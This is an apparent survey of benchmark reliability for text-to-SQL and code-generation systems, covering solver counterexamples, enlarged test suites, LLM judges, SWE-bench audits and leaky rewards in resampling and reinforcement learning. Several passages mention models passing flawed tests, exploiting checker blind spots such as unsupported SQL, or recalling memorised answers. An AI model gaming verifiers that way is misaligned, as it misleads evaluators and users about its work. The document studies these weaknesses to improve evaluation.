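The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) traces the comparison of query results back to 1996. Other early evaluations compared the text of the queries. Spider, a benchmark from 2018, loosened this text comparison with exact set match, in which a script splits both queries into clauses and checks that they contain the same ones. The order of two conditions no longer matters, but `SELECT MAX(date)` still fails against a gold query that sorts the dates in descending order and takes the first, even though both return the same date from any table with at least one row and no missing dates.

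Zhong and colleagues measured how often exact set match and result comparison misjudge queries, using the output of 21 systems on Spider's 1,034 development questions. Exact set match had a false-negative rate of 2.6% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. Comparing results on Spider's original databases accepted wrong queries on 6.5% of questions on average, and on 11% of the hardest ones.

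Their yardstick was a stricter test, in which a candidate must match the gold query on a whole suite of databases. They build the suite in three steps:

1. Make small changes to the gold query, one at a time. If it contains `age >= 34`, for example, its "neighbours" include queries with `age > 34` and `age >= 33`, and one without the condition.
2. Generate 1,000 random databases for the schema, mixing in constants from the gold query and values close to them.
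3. Go through these databases and keep each one that distinguishes the gold query from a neighbour that no database kept so far distinguishes from it.

The neighbours serve the same purpose as the mutants in the work of Budd and colleagues. A gold query had 94 neighbours on average, and 42 databases were enough to distinguish it from nearly all of them. Spider's original databases failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from the gold query. The 1,000 random databases failed to distinguish less than 1%, and many of those neighbours were equivalent to the gold query.

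One neighbour that the suite missed asks for dogs whose age is at most the average, while the gold query asks for dogs below the average. The two queries return different results only if the database contains a dog of exactly average age, which random data rarely do. The suite also depends only on the gold query, so it may never trigger a condition that appears only in the candidate. Zhong and colleagues had not seen a model exploit this, but they warned that models might do so once researchers optimised for the metric.

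They also checked by hand 100 candidates that had passed the suite but failed exact set match, and judged all of them equivalent to the gold query. Their standard was somewhat lenient, however. Their published examples of equivalent queries include `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(state)`, which return different counts when a state is missing.

### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

Instead of preparing databases in advance, a checker can read both queries and search for a database on which they differ. VeriEQL, a tool that Yang He and colleagues published in 2024, does this with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Klopfenstein and colleagues explain the method with a table R that has the columns *id* and *dob* (date of birth), and two queries:

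- `SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1`
- `SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2`

With a limit of one row per table, the check works as follows:

1. VeriEQL writes the row as (x₁, x₂), with an unknown in place of each value.
2. It describes the result of the first query by a constraint. If x₁ > 1, the result is a row containing x₁, and otherwise that row is marked as deleted.
3. It does the same for the second query, with x₁ > 2.
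4. It adds the demand that the two results differ.
5. The solver looks for values that satisfy all of this at once and returns x₁ = 2.

Among whole numbers, only x₁ = 2 makes the two results differ. If x₁ is 1 or less, both results are empty, and if it is 3 or more, both contain x₁. The counterexample database is therefore a table with one row whose *id* is 2.

If the solver proves that no values satisfy the formula, the queries agree on every database with at most one row per table, whereas an ordinary test checks only one database. The checker then tries two rows per table, then three, up to a fixed limit. This procedure is called a bounded equivalence check.

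Finding no counterexample within the row limit does not prove that the queries are equivalent, because no algorithm can compute a limit that is always high enough. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* notes that people trust such results anyway. Even simple queries can differ only on tables with more rows than the usual limits. For example, `HAVING COUNT(*) > 10` and `HAVING COUNT(*) >= 10` on a single table give different results only if some group has exactly ten rows, so a check of up to five rows cannot tell them apart.

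### Why the database is then run on a real engine

The solver works with a mathematical description of SQL, and a real database system may behave differently. Klopfenstein and colleagues therefore run both queries on the counterexample in SQLite, the system that BIRD uses, and discard the counterexample if the results match. They say these false alarms occur because the description only approximates some operations and because some queries have more than one correct result.

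An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, tested VeriEQL and two other solver-based tools on six sets of queries. Depending on the tool and the set, 0.61% to 24.43% of all query pairs produced a counterexample that failed when run on the real database system. Most of these failures involved ties. In one example, two queries return the department with the fewest employees but join the tables in opposite orders. When two departments tie, VeriEQL predicts that the queries will return different departments. On the same data, they do in MySQL, but in SQLite both return the same department.

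Running both queries on the solver's counterexample removes false alarms but can't find differences the solver missed. Suppose two employees are aged 20 and 21, and one query computes their average age as `AVG(age)` and the other as `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)`. SQLite returns 20.5 for the first and 20 for the second, because it drops the fraction when dividing whole numbers. MySQL returns 20.5 for both, and SQL Server returns 20 for both. VeriEQL classifies the queries as equivalent, which is wrong for SQLite.

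### What the search found on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues extended VeriEQL to handle dates, strings and more of the functions used in text-to-SQL, and called the evaluation method SpotIt. They obtained the queries that ten leading systems had written for 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set. SpotIt checked only queries that had already passed the official test. It allowed up to five rows per table and 600 seconds of computing time per check.

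The system with the highest official score, CSC-32B, fell from 71.32% to 58.80%. When the researchers also tested each system's candidates on the counterexamples found for the other systems, CSC-32B's score fell to 57.82%. In total, SpotIt refuted 207 of the roughly 1,094 CSC-32B candidates that had passed, or 19%. With the shared counterexamples, the ten systems' scores fell by between 10.2 and 14.3 percentage points.

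Some systems lost more than others, which changed the ranking. CSC-32B dropped from first place to fourth and Alpha-SQL from third to sixth, while GenaSQL-2 rose from second to first with 59.13%. The four lowest-ranked systems kept their places. In many of the refuted pairs, the error was in the gold query.

The search took less than four seconds on average to find a counterexample. Depending on the system, 93% to 96% of the counterexamples were also valid in SQLite.

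The researchers varied the row limit from one to seven for CSC-32B. Two rows revealed many more differences than one, but going beyond three added very little. An and Rigger saw a similar pattern with VeriEQL. It found 45% fewer counterexamples on Spider with a limit of one row than with a limit of two, while a limit of three made the search 13.6 times slower on BIRD for a marginal gain. Most of the mistakes that these tools can detect therefore show up on very small databases. The experiments can't show how many mistakes need more rows than the solver can handle in the time allowed.

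Small limits also make the check fast enough to use during training. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) uses VeriEQL, limited to two rows and 30 seconds, as a second check on candidates that match the gold result.

### Databases that cover a query's behaviour

ParSEval, the tool by Chen and colleagues, breaks a query into its operations, such as filtering and joining, and lists the different ways each can behave. For instance, a row can pass or fail a filter, and it may or may not match a row in the other table of a join. A solver then constructs small databases that trigger these behaviours, and a real database system runs the queries on them.

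For a query that selects players under 25 with a rating above 8, ParSEval might first create Abby, aged 20 with a rating of 8.5, and Burnie, aged 26 with a rating of 7. This gives each filter one row that passes and one that fails, but it does not cover a player who passes the age filter and has no matching row among the high ratings. ParSEval therefore creates a second database in which Burnie is 24.

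This approach can reveal differences that neighbour queries miss. Suppose the gold query returns all players for whom nobody has a higher rating, while the candidate sorts players from highest to lowest rating and takes the first. Their results differ when two players tie for the highest rating. Changing one condition or constant in the gold query doesn't turn it into the candidate, so a test suite that distinguishes the gold query from all its neighbours may not contain a tie.

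To measure how many errors each method finds, Chen and colleagues labelled 1,534 pairs of gold and generated queries from BIRD by hand. They judged 979 of them not equivalent, and the methods detected the following shares of these:

| Method | Approach | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| ParSEval | solver-built databases, then execution | 91.01% |
| Zhong and colleagues' suites | random databases, then execution | 76.30% |
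| VeriEQL | bounded search | 46.17% |
| SQLSolver | proof for databases of any size | 27.89% |

The two lower figures mainly reflect SQL features that the tools did not support. In this comparison, ParSEval and the random generator built databases from both queries. Chen and colleagues also tested suites that ParSEval had built from the gold queries alone, as a benchmark would need. They checked by hand the cases where these suites and BIRD's own databases disagreed, and counted 180 false positives for BIRD and 41 for ParSEval. The ParSEval databases took up only 88 megabytes, compared with 1.7 gigabytes for BIRD's.

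BIRD's databases missed, for example, a candidate that selected single payments above 100,000 when the gold query selected accounts whose payments totaled more than 100,000. ParSEval's suites missed some candidates that joined an extra table, because the gold query did not use that table and the suites therefore contained no rows for it.

An and Rigger's own tool, SQLWitness, doesn't use a solver. It fills small tables with random choices from a short list of values. For whole numbers, the list starts with 0, 1 and NULL. If a query contains `age >= 20`, the tool adds 19, 20 and 21. It then runs both queries on the real system, gradually increases the number of rows, and stops when several consecutive databases produce no new outcome for the queries' conditions. SQLWitness takes 0.12 seconds per pair on average, and it refuted more pairs than any other tool tested on all six sets.

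To compare the tools by type of error, An and Rigger collected 1,111 pairs from Spider and BIRD that SQLWitness, ParSEval or VeriEQL had refuted. Of the pairs that differed in how they handled strings, VeriEQL refuted 14% and SQLWitness 88%. Of those that differed in how they handled NULL, ParSEval refuted 61% and SQLWitness 97%. SQLWitness never refuted 50 of the 1,111 pairs in ten attempts. Some could be refuted only with a value that was not on its list. For example, sorting by longitude and by its absolute value give different orders only if some longitude is negative, and the list contained no negative numbers. Others required several rows to match in a particular way, which a solver can arrange directly. An and Rigger therefore suggest running the fast random search first and giving the solver only the pairs that remain.

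### A language model as the judge

*FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge the candidates. The prompt contains the question, the schema, the gold query, the candidate, any background information the benchmark supplies, and a list of typical errors to look for. If the candidate's results match the gold query's, the list covers ways a wrong query might pass by luck, such as mishandling NULLs or ties. If they differ, it covers reasons the candidate might still be right, such as an acceptable change in column order or a mistake in the gold query.

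To test the judge, the researchers took 200 BIRD candidates from two systems: 100 that had passed the official check and 100 that had failed it. Three SQL experts assessed them all and settled their disagreements by discussion. They rejected 21 of the candidates that had passed and accepted 17 of those that had failed. Execution accuracy therefore agreed with the experts on 162 of the 200 candidates, while FLEX, with GPT-4o as the judge, agreed on 187. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 100 here, was 62 for execution accuracy and 87 for FLEX.

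Most of this improvement came from the failed candidates, where FLEX agreed with the experts 99 times out of 100. It still disagreed with them on 12 of the candidates that had passed. FLEX also doesn't provide a database on which anyone could run the queries to confirm its verdicts. Without the gold query and its result, kappa fell to 29, so FLEX relied heavily on them.

SpotIt re-examines only candidate queries that passed, so it can only lower a score. FLEX can also accept candidates that failed, and it raised BIRD scores by an average of 2.6 points across 50 systems. On BIRD's most difficult questions, however, wrong queries that passed outnumbered correct queries that failed.

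The three studies nevertheless give similar estimates of how many passing candidates are wrong:

| Study of BIRD | How it identified errors | Passed | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klopfenstein and colleagues | solver search | 1,094 | 207 (19%) |
| Kim and colleagues | three SQL experts | 100 | 21 (21%) |
| Chen and colleagues | examination by hand | about 760 | 180 (24%) |

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the studies covered different systems and used different standards. Kim and colleagues' experts judged whether a candidate query answered the question, while the other two studies compared the candidate with the gold query.

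### Could the counterexample database exist?

A solver may refute a candidate with a database that could never occur in practice, a problem Zhong and colleagues foresaw in 2020. In a table of basketball results, a column that records whether team A won should always agree with the two scores, but a random generator can fill it with values that contradict them. If the gold query reads that column, a candidate that compares the scores may then return a different result and be rejected.

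SpotIt already excluded one kind of artificial counterexample, where one query returns nothing and the other returns a NULL. In a 2026 follow-up, Klopfenstein and colleagues went further and extracted rules from BIRD's own data. Their program looks for five patterns:

- the range of a numerical column
- a short list of permitted values
- the absence of NULLs
- one column determining another
- one column never exceeding another

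Rules that hold in the existing data may not hold in general. In one BIRD database, average incomes run from 8,110 to 12,541. The gold query for one question selects incomes from 8,000 to 9,000 inclusive, but a candidate query requires more than 8,000. If the range in the data were treated as a rule, no income could be exactly 8,000, and the error would go undetected. A language model, GPT-5.1, therefore reviewed all 6,264 extracted rules, kept 1,916 and widened some of the ranges.

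The table shows results for the five systems with the highest official scores. The search without extracted rules uses only the constraints declared in the schema. The follow-up did not share counterexamples between systems.

| System | Official test | Search without extracted rules | Search with reviewed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32% | 60.10% | 63.43% |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 60.89% | 63.56% |
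| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 56.91% | 60.56% |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% | 60.50% | 63.17% |
| CSC-7B | 69.17% | 59.91% | 62.26% |

The objection therefore holds for some of the refutations, but not most. Adding the rules to the search restored between a quarter and a third of the points that each of the ten systems had lost without them. About 121 of CSC-32B's candidates are still refuted, or 11% of those that passed. The ranking also changed less with the rules, and CSC-32B came second.

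Which databases count as possible is partly a matter of judgement. Two BIRD questions ask for the most common value in a column, one for the nationality of racing drivers and the other for the type of chemical bonds. Each candidate query counts the values in the column, while the gold query counts the rows, so their results can differ only if a value is missing. Neither column has missing values in BIRD. GPT-5.1 kept the rule that every bond has a type but dropped the rule that every driver has a nationality, so the candidate query for bonds passed and the one for drivers failed.

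Some unrealistic databases also remain, because the five patterns can't express every rule. For example, none can require the winner column to agree with the scores. Klopfenstein and colleagues let the user make the final choice of rules. A 2026 version of ParSEval, also by Chen and colleagues, similarly lets developers compare results with and without key constraints, and under set or bag semantics.

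### Queries that the checker cannot handle

SpotIt counts a candidate as correct if the checker does not support one of the queries or runs out of time. On BIRD this makes only a modest difference. The checker supported about 95% of CSC-32B's passing candidates, leaving 56 unsupported. Even if all 56 were wrong, the share of refuted candidates would rise only from 19% to 24%.

The effect is much larger on Spider 2.0, a newer benchmark with more complex queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues tested two systems on its 135 SQLite questions:

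| System | Passed the official test | Supported by the checker | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSQL | 46 | 28 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 29 | 8 |

GPT-5's score fell only from 42.2% to 36.3%, but the checker could examine only about half of its passing queries and refuted 28% of those. For OmniSQL, it refuted 57% of the passing queries it could examine. About half of the unsupported queries used window functions, which compute a value such as a rank for each row from a group of related rows. Because unsupported queries still count as passing, a system can score higher under this method by writing SQL that the checker does not support.

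The solver-based tools fail more often on other versions of SQL. An and Rigger found that the tools failed on at least 44% of the pairs in a PostgreSQL version of some BIRD questions, and on at least 95% of the pairs in a set written for SQL Server.

VeriEQL sometimes returns a wrong verdict rather than an explicit failure, which would at least let the evaluator know that the pair remains unchecked. In one of An and Rigger's examples, it treats the conditions `name = 'a'` and `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'` as equivalent, although a row with 'b' in `name2` and a value other than 'a' in `name` satisfies only the second. An and Rigger recommend that such tools return "unknown" when they do not model an operation accurately.

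## How many wrong programs pass their test suites?

Programming benchmarks usually test each candidate program on several inputs, but wrong programs still pass. Researchers first measured how often this happens on short programming problems. In 2025 and 2026 they measured it on changes to large existing projects, where they also found many tests that reject correct programs.

### Short programming problems

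*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaCode, a system that wrote programs for programming contests. To find out how far they could trust their test results, Li, Choi and colleagues went through several datasets, chose 50 problems in each that one of their models had apparently solved, and read one passing program for each problem. The datasets included APPS, an older collection of programming problems, and their own CodeContests.

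| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong among 50 passing programs |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% |

They made the added tests by changing existing inputs slightly, for example by raising a number by one or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected output. They also dropped problems whose tests all had the same answer, because a program that always prints one answer, such as "YES", could pass them.

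The 4% is two programs out of fifty, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The model also had up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, which gave it many chances to produce a wrong program that passes the tests.

A year later, Liu, Xia and colleagues enlarged HumanEval's test suites from an average of 9.6 tests per problem to 764.1. ChatGPT generated about 30 inputs from each reference program, and a script produced up to 1,000 more by making small changes to those, such as repeating an item in a list. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed were wrong. That is half the rate in the AlphaCode study, which gave a small model 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem instead of one.

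One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was supposed to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The elements happened to come out in order on the original test inputs, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

Most of the 764 tests turned out to be unnecessary. Liu, Xia and colleagues selected small subsets by different criteria and added them to the original tests:

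| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to execute the same branches of the code as the full set | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to eliminate the same mutants of the reference | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three criteria together | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full set | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Executing every branch of a program reveals little about whether it is correct, as with Morell and Hamlet's program for finding the larger of two numbers. Mistakes that other models have already made are a much better guide for choosing tests.

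### Patches to existing software

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses larger tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of an issue, which is a bug report or a request, and the project's code from before the developers dealt with it. A model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. The developers' patch is the reference. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a patch must pass some tests that failed before the developers' fix, to check that it solves the issue, and some that already passed, to check that it breaks nothing else. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, in August 2024, after software engineers had removed tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

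Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches, written by three systems, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's test files, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a functionality test that the developers' patch passed.

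A tool called PatchDiff then searched for further differences. It traces which functions the existing tests call on the way to the changed code. For up to ten of these functions, a language model writes new tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. The tool runs each test 20 times with each patch to exclude random failures. It found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

Finally, they took 77 of the 260 and judged by hand whether each patch was wrong:

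- 22 were wrong. Half of these solved the issue but broke something else.
- 4 were right.
- 51 could have been either, because the issue did not settle the point on which the patches differed.

If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 wrong patches failed the developers' tests, though PatchDiff found no difference. That brings the total to 97 of 877 patches, or 11%, and lowers the three systems' scores by about six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be 31%. Both figures could be too low, since PatchDiff can miss differences.

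### Why a difference proves less for programs

A counterexample database proves a candidate query wrong if the gold query is right. For patches, two thirds of the differences that Wang and colleagues examined did not show whether the patch was correct.

The reason is that a program's task often allows more than one behaviour. Let A be the set of inputs that the program has to handle, and S(x) the set of acceptable outputs on input x. A candidate p is correct if

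$$p(x)\in S(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in A.$$

A correct reference r satisfies the same condition, so p(x) ≠ r(x) proves p wrong only if x belongs to A and r(x) is the only acceptable output. For a query, A contains the databases that obey the schema's constraints, and usually only one result is acceptable, apart from ties. For a patch, often nobody has written down A or S.

In one of the undecided cases, the plotting library matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to a file. Both the developers' patch and the generated patch stop the crash, but only the developers' patch still gives access to the canvas the figure was drawn on after the figure is reloaded. The only request in the issue was to stop the crash, so S contains both behaviours unless the users had an expectation that they never wrote down.

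Programs can also differ on inputs outside A. Two of the four correct patches behaved differently only on inputs the function was never meant to receive. For HumanEval, Liu, Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by writing down rules for the permitted inputs of 83 of the 164 problems (for example, that a number must be positive) and discarding tests that broke them.

Other differences are clear errors. In the algebra library SymPy, creating a point with automatic simplification turned off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real. The developers corrected the check, whereas a generated patch skipped it whenever simplification was off, so SymPy accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

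### Strengthening the tests

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used GPT-4o to write additional tests and ran them on both the generated patches and the developers' patches. Two of the researchers reviewed by hand the cases where the results differed. The team found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 23 in SWE-bench Lite (a set of 300 tasks) and 26 in SWE-bench Verified, with some tasks in both. On these tasks, the new tests showed that 170 of 599 passing patches in Lite (28%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (16%) were wrong. These percentages cover only tasks found to have weak tests, so they can't be compared with the 11% for all passing patches.

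In one of these tasks, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test covered only data with values missing from both x and y. An IBM system wrote a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the remaining lists differ in length. The patch passed the original test but fails when only x has a missing value.

Some errors came from the script that reads SWE-bench's test logs, not from the choice of inputs. The script misread the names of many tests, for example when an entry ran over two lines. Correcting it exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. With the new tests and the corrected script, the leading system on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up.

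*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect by deliberately looking for weaknesses in the tests. A language model wrote altered versions of the developers' patch, and three models voted on whether each version was equivalent to the original. If a wrong version passed the tests, a model wrote a new test to reject it. If an equivalent version failed, a model loosened the test responsible. This process strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems that had previously passed. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

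For any finite set of tests, some wrong program passes them all, so it is not surprising that half of the tasks could be strengthened. The rejected patches are stronger evidence because real systems wrote them. But the 20% counts every patch that fails a new test as wrong, including any correct patches that the new tests reject. One new test concerns an issue in the web framework Django that asked for a different way of passing a database password to another program. The original test used only a text password, and 25 patches that passed it fail if the password is a number. The developers' patch converts numbers to text. Whether the 25 patches are wrong depends on whether a numeric password is a permitted input, and the issue was only about how to pass the password on.

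The 20% is close to the 19% of passing queries that the solver search refuted on BIRD, but the two figures are hard to compare. The queries had passed on a single database, whereas the patches had passed a whole test suite. A refuted query also provably differs from the gold query, while a patch can fail because a language model has misjudged what the task requires. The hand-checked figures are also hard to compare, because the SQL experts reached a verdict on every query in their sample, but Wang and colleagues left most of the differing patches undecided.

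### Tests that reject correct programs

Defects in HumanEval's reference programs could also have caused correct programs to fail. Liu, Xia and colleagues found defects in 18 of the references (11%), of which ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases and three were too slow. One reference, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets. The original tests did not include such a date, but a correct program would have failed new tests generated by running this reference. Liu, Xia and colleagues therefore rewrote all the references before generating more tests.

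For SWE-bench Verified, the problem became serious as scores approached the top. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests require a particular implementation. For one task in the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A correct patch that uses another name fails.
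- In 18.8%, the tests check for things that nobody asked for. For one SymPy task, the developers' patch solved three issues at once and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model contains only one.
- The remaining 5.1% have other flaws.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a strong model had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated only 5% to 10%. A system that scores 80.9%, the highest score OpenAI mentions, fails about 95 tasks, which is not many more than the 82 with known flaws.

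A model can still pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of the flawed tests and this exposure to the answers, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

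OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Software engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1%). Tests that let incomplete solutions pass were the main problem in only 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Most of the other broken tasks had overly strict tests or left out requirements that the tests enforce. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that a separate audit of the whole set found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

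For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. That adjustment is large, because the maintainers approved only 68% of the 47 human-written patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had already accepted.

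Maintainers rejected some AI patches because they did not solve the issue or broke other code, but rejected others only for poor style, so the rejection rate is not a rate of wrong programs. The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted tasks with unfair tests, whether or not a model had written a correct patch for them.

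## What happens when models are trained or selected on execution results?

A wrong query that passes a benchmark's test slightly raises one score. But developers also use execution results to choose which of several candidates to deliver and which outputs to reward when they train a model. How well either works depends on how many of the passing candidates are wrong.

### Selecting candidates that pass

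Suppose that a share p of a model's candidates is correct, that every correct candidate passes, and that a share f of the wrong ones passes too. The share of correct candidates among those that pass is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose 60% of a model's candidates are correct (p = 0.6) and 20% of the wrong ones pass the tests (f = 0.2). Correct passes then make up 60% of all candidates and wrong passes 8%, so 12% of the passes are wrong. If p = 0.1 and f = 0.1, correct passes make up 10% and wrong passes 9%, so 47% of the passes are wrong. This share is higher despite the stricter tests because the second model produces many more wrong candidates. Tests that reject correct candidates raise the share further. If half of the second model's correct candidates fail, 64% of its passes are wrong.

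In resampling, a model writes candidates until one passes, and the user receives that one. Each candidate passes with probability s = p + (1 − p)f, and a passing candidate is correct with probability p/s, however many failed before it. After at most N tries, the user has a correct candidate with probability

$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and extends it to several models and to tasks of varying difficulty. As N grows, the expression in brackets approaches 1. Success therefore approaches p/s, which is the ratio above, and never exceeds it. For p = f = 0.1:

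| Tries allowed | At least one candidate is correct | User receives a correct one | User receives a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% | 42% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 53% | 47% |

With 50 tries, a correct candidate almost certainly turns up if the model keeps writing, but a wrong one often passes first.

The argument comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which selected programs using the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems, and then checked them with much larger test suites. The weaker a model was, the more often its programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

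Stroebl and colleagues also counted each correct program as a benefit of 1 and each wrong program that passed as a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they examined, even though extra tries carried no penalty. The limit is low because models solve easy tasks within a few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard ones. If a model never solves a task but 10% of its wrong programs pass, the probability of delivering a wrong program is 10% with one try and 88% with 20.

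Iyengar repeated part of the study with 17 models and found that wrong programs by stronger models pass HumanEval's original tests more often. This rate, f, ranges from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Weaker models' passing programs can still be wrong more often, because weaker models write more wrong programs. If 10% of Vicuna-7B's programs and 90% of GPT-4o's were correct, the formula would give 12% wrong programs among Vicuna-7B's passes and 3% among GPT-4o's. Because f varies between models, it has to be measured again for each new model, even on the same test suite.

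### Rewarding candidates that pass

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding outputs that an automatic verifier accepts. For text-to-SQL, a training step usually works like this:

1. The model writes a group of candidate queries for the same question.
2. The verifier runs each one and gives it a reward of 1 if the result matches that of the gold query, and 0 otherwise.
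3. The training algorithm changes the model so that candidates with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes the strength of this push, called the advantage, for candidate i as

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

Suppose that of eight candidate queries, two are correct, one is wrong but passes, and five fail. Each of the three passing queries has an advantage of 1.29, and each failing query has −0.77. The algorithm therefore reinforces the wrong query as strongly as the correct ones. If the wrong query is the only one that passes, its advantage is 2.65.

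Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that errors from a weak test suite differ from random noise in the rewards, because the suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Earlier experiments found that training tolerates random errors in up to 15% of rewards with little loss, because those errors average out.

### How many rewarded queries are wrong?

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* introduces the training method ReViSQL and measures its false positives. Over 300 training steps with Kimi-K2.6, VeriEQL searched for counterexamples to the queries that earned a reward. It refuted 32.8% of them on average, and between 28.8% and 38.4% at different points in training. The rate did not decline as the model improved.

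In one example, the gold query averages a customer's order totals, while the model's query averages the prices of single order lines. If a customer has one order with two items at $10 and $20 and another with one item at $30, the average order is $30 and the average line is $20. Both queries returned the same result in training because the customer in the training data had only one line in each order.

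The ReViSQL team therefore added the bounded check to the reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the results differ},\\ 1 & \text{if they match and VeriEQL does not refute the query},\\ 0.8 & \text{if they match but VeriEQL refutes it}.\end{cases}$$

Queries that VeriEQL cannot process in time, or at all, receive the full reward. Because VeriEQL is not fully reliable, the team lowered the reward for refuted queries instead of removing it.

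The effect of the lower reward depends on the rest of the group. In the example with eight candidates, the wrong query's advantage under GRPO's formula falls from 1.29 to 0.99, so training still reinforces it. But if the other seven candidates are all correct, its advantage is −2.65. Without the check, all eight would have had the same reward, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

The complete method reached 91.4% and 93.8% on two expert-corrected versions of a BIRD subset, 2.8 and 3.8 points higher than with the plain reward. The gains removed 25% and 38% of the errors left under the plain reward, but they are small next to the 14 to 17 points the method lost when trained on BIRD's uncorrected data. The comparison does not show how much the bounded check contributed, because the complete method also penalises the model for failing to work through the background information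 supplied with a question. In a pilot, adding these penalties reduced the failures caused by ignoring that information from 8 of 33 to 1 of 23.

### Could the simplified schemas inflate the rate?

The average of 32.8% is well above the 19% of CSC-32B's passing queries that Klopfenstein and colleagues refuted, even though their check allowed five rows per table and ReViSQL's allowed only two. The studies used different models and questions, but part of the difference could come from unrealistic counterexamples.

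Before each check, ReViSQL's software converts every column to whole numbers or text. The paper describes this step without mentioning keys or other constraints. If the check ignores them, it can refute a query with a database that the schema forbids, such as one in which two orders share a number. Treating dates as text can have a similar effect, since two ways of extracting the year may agree on every date but differ on the text "abc". The team reports no manual check of the refuted queries.

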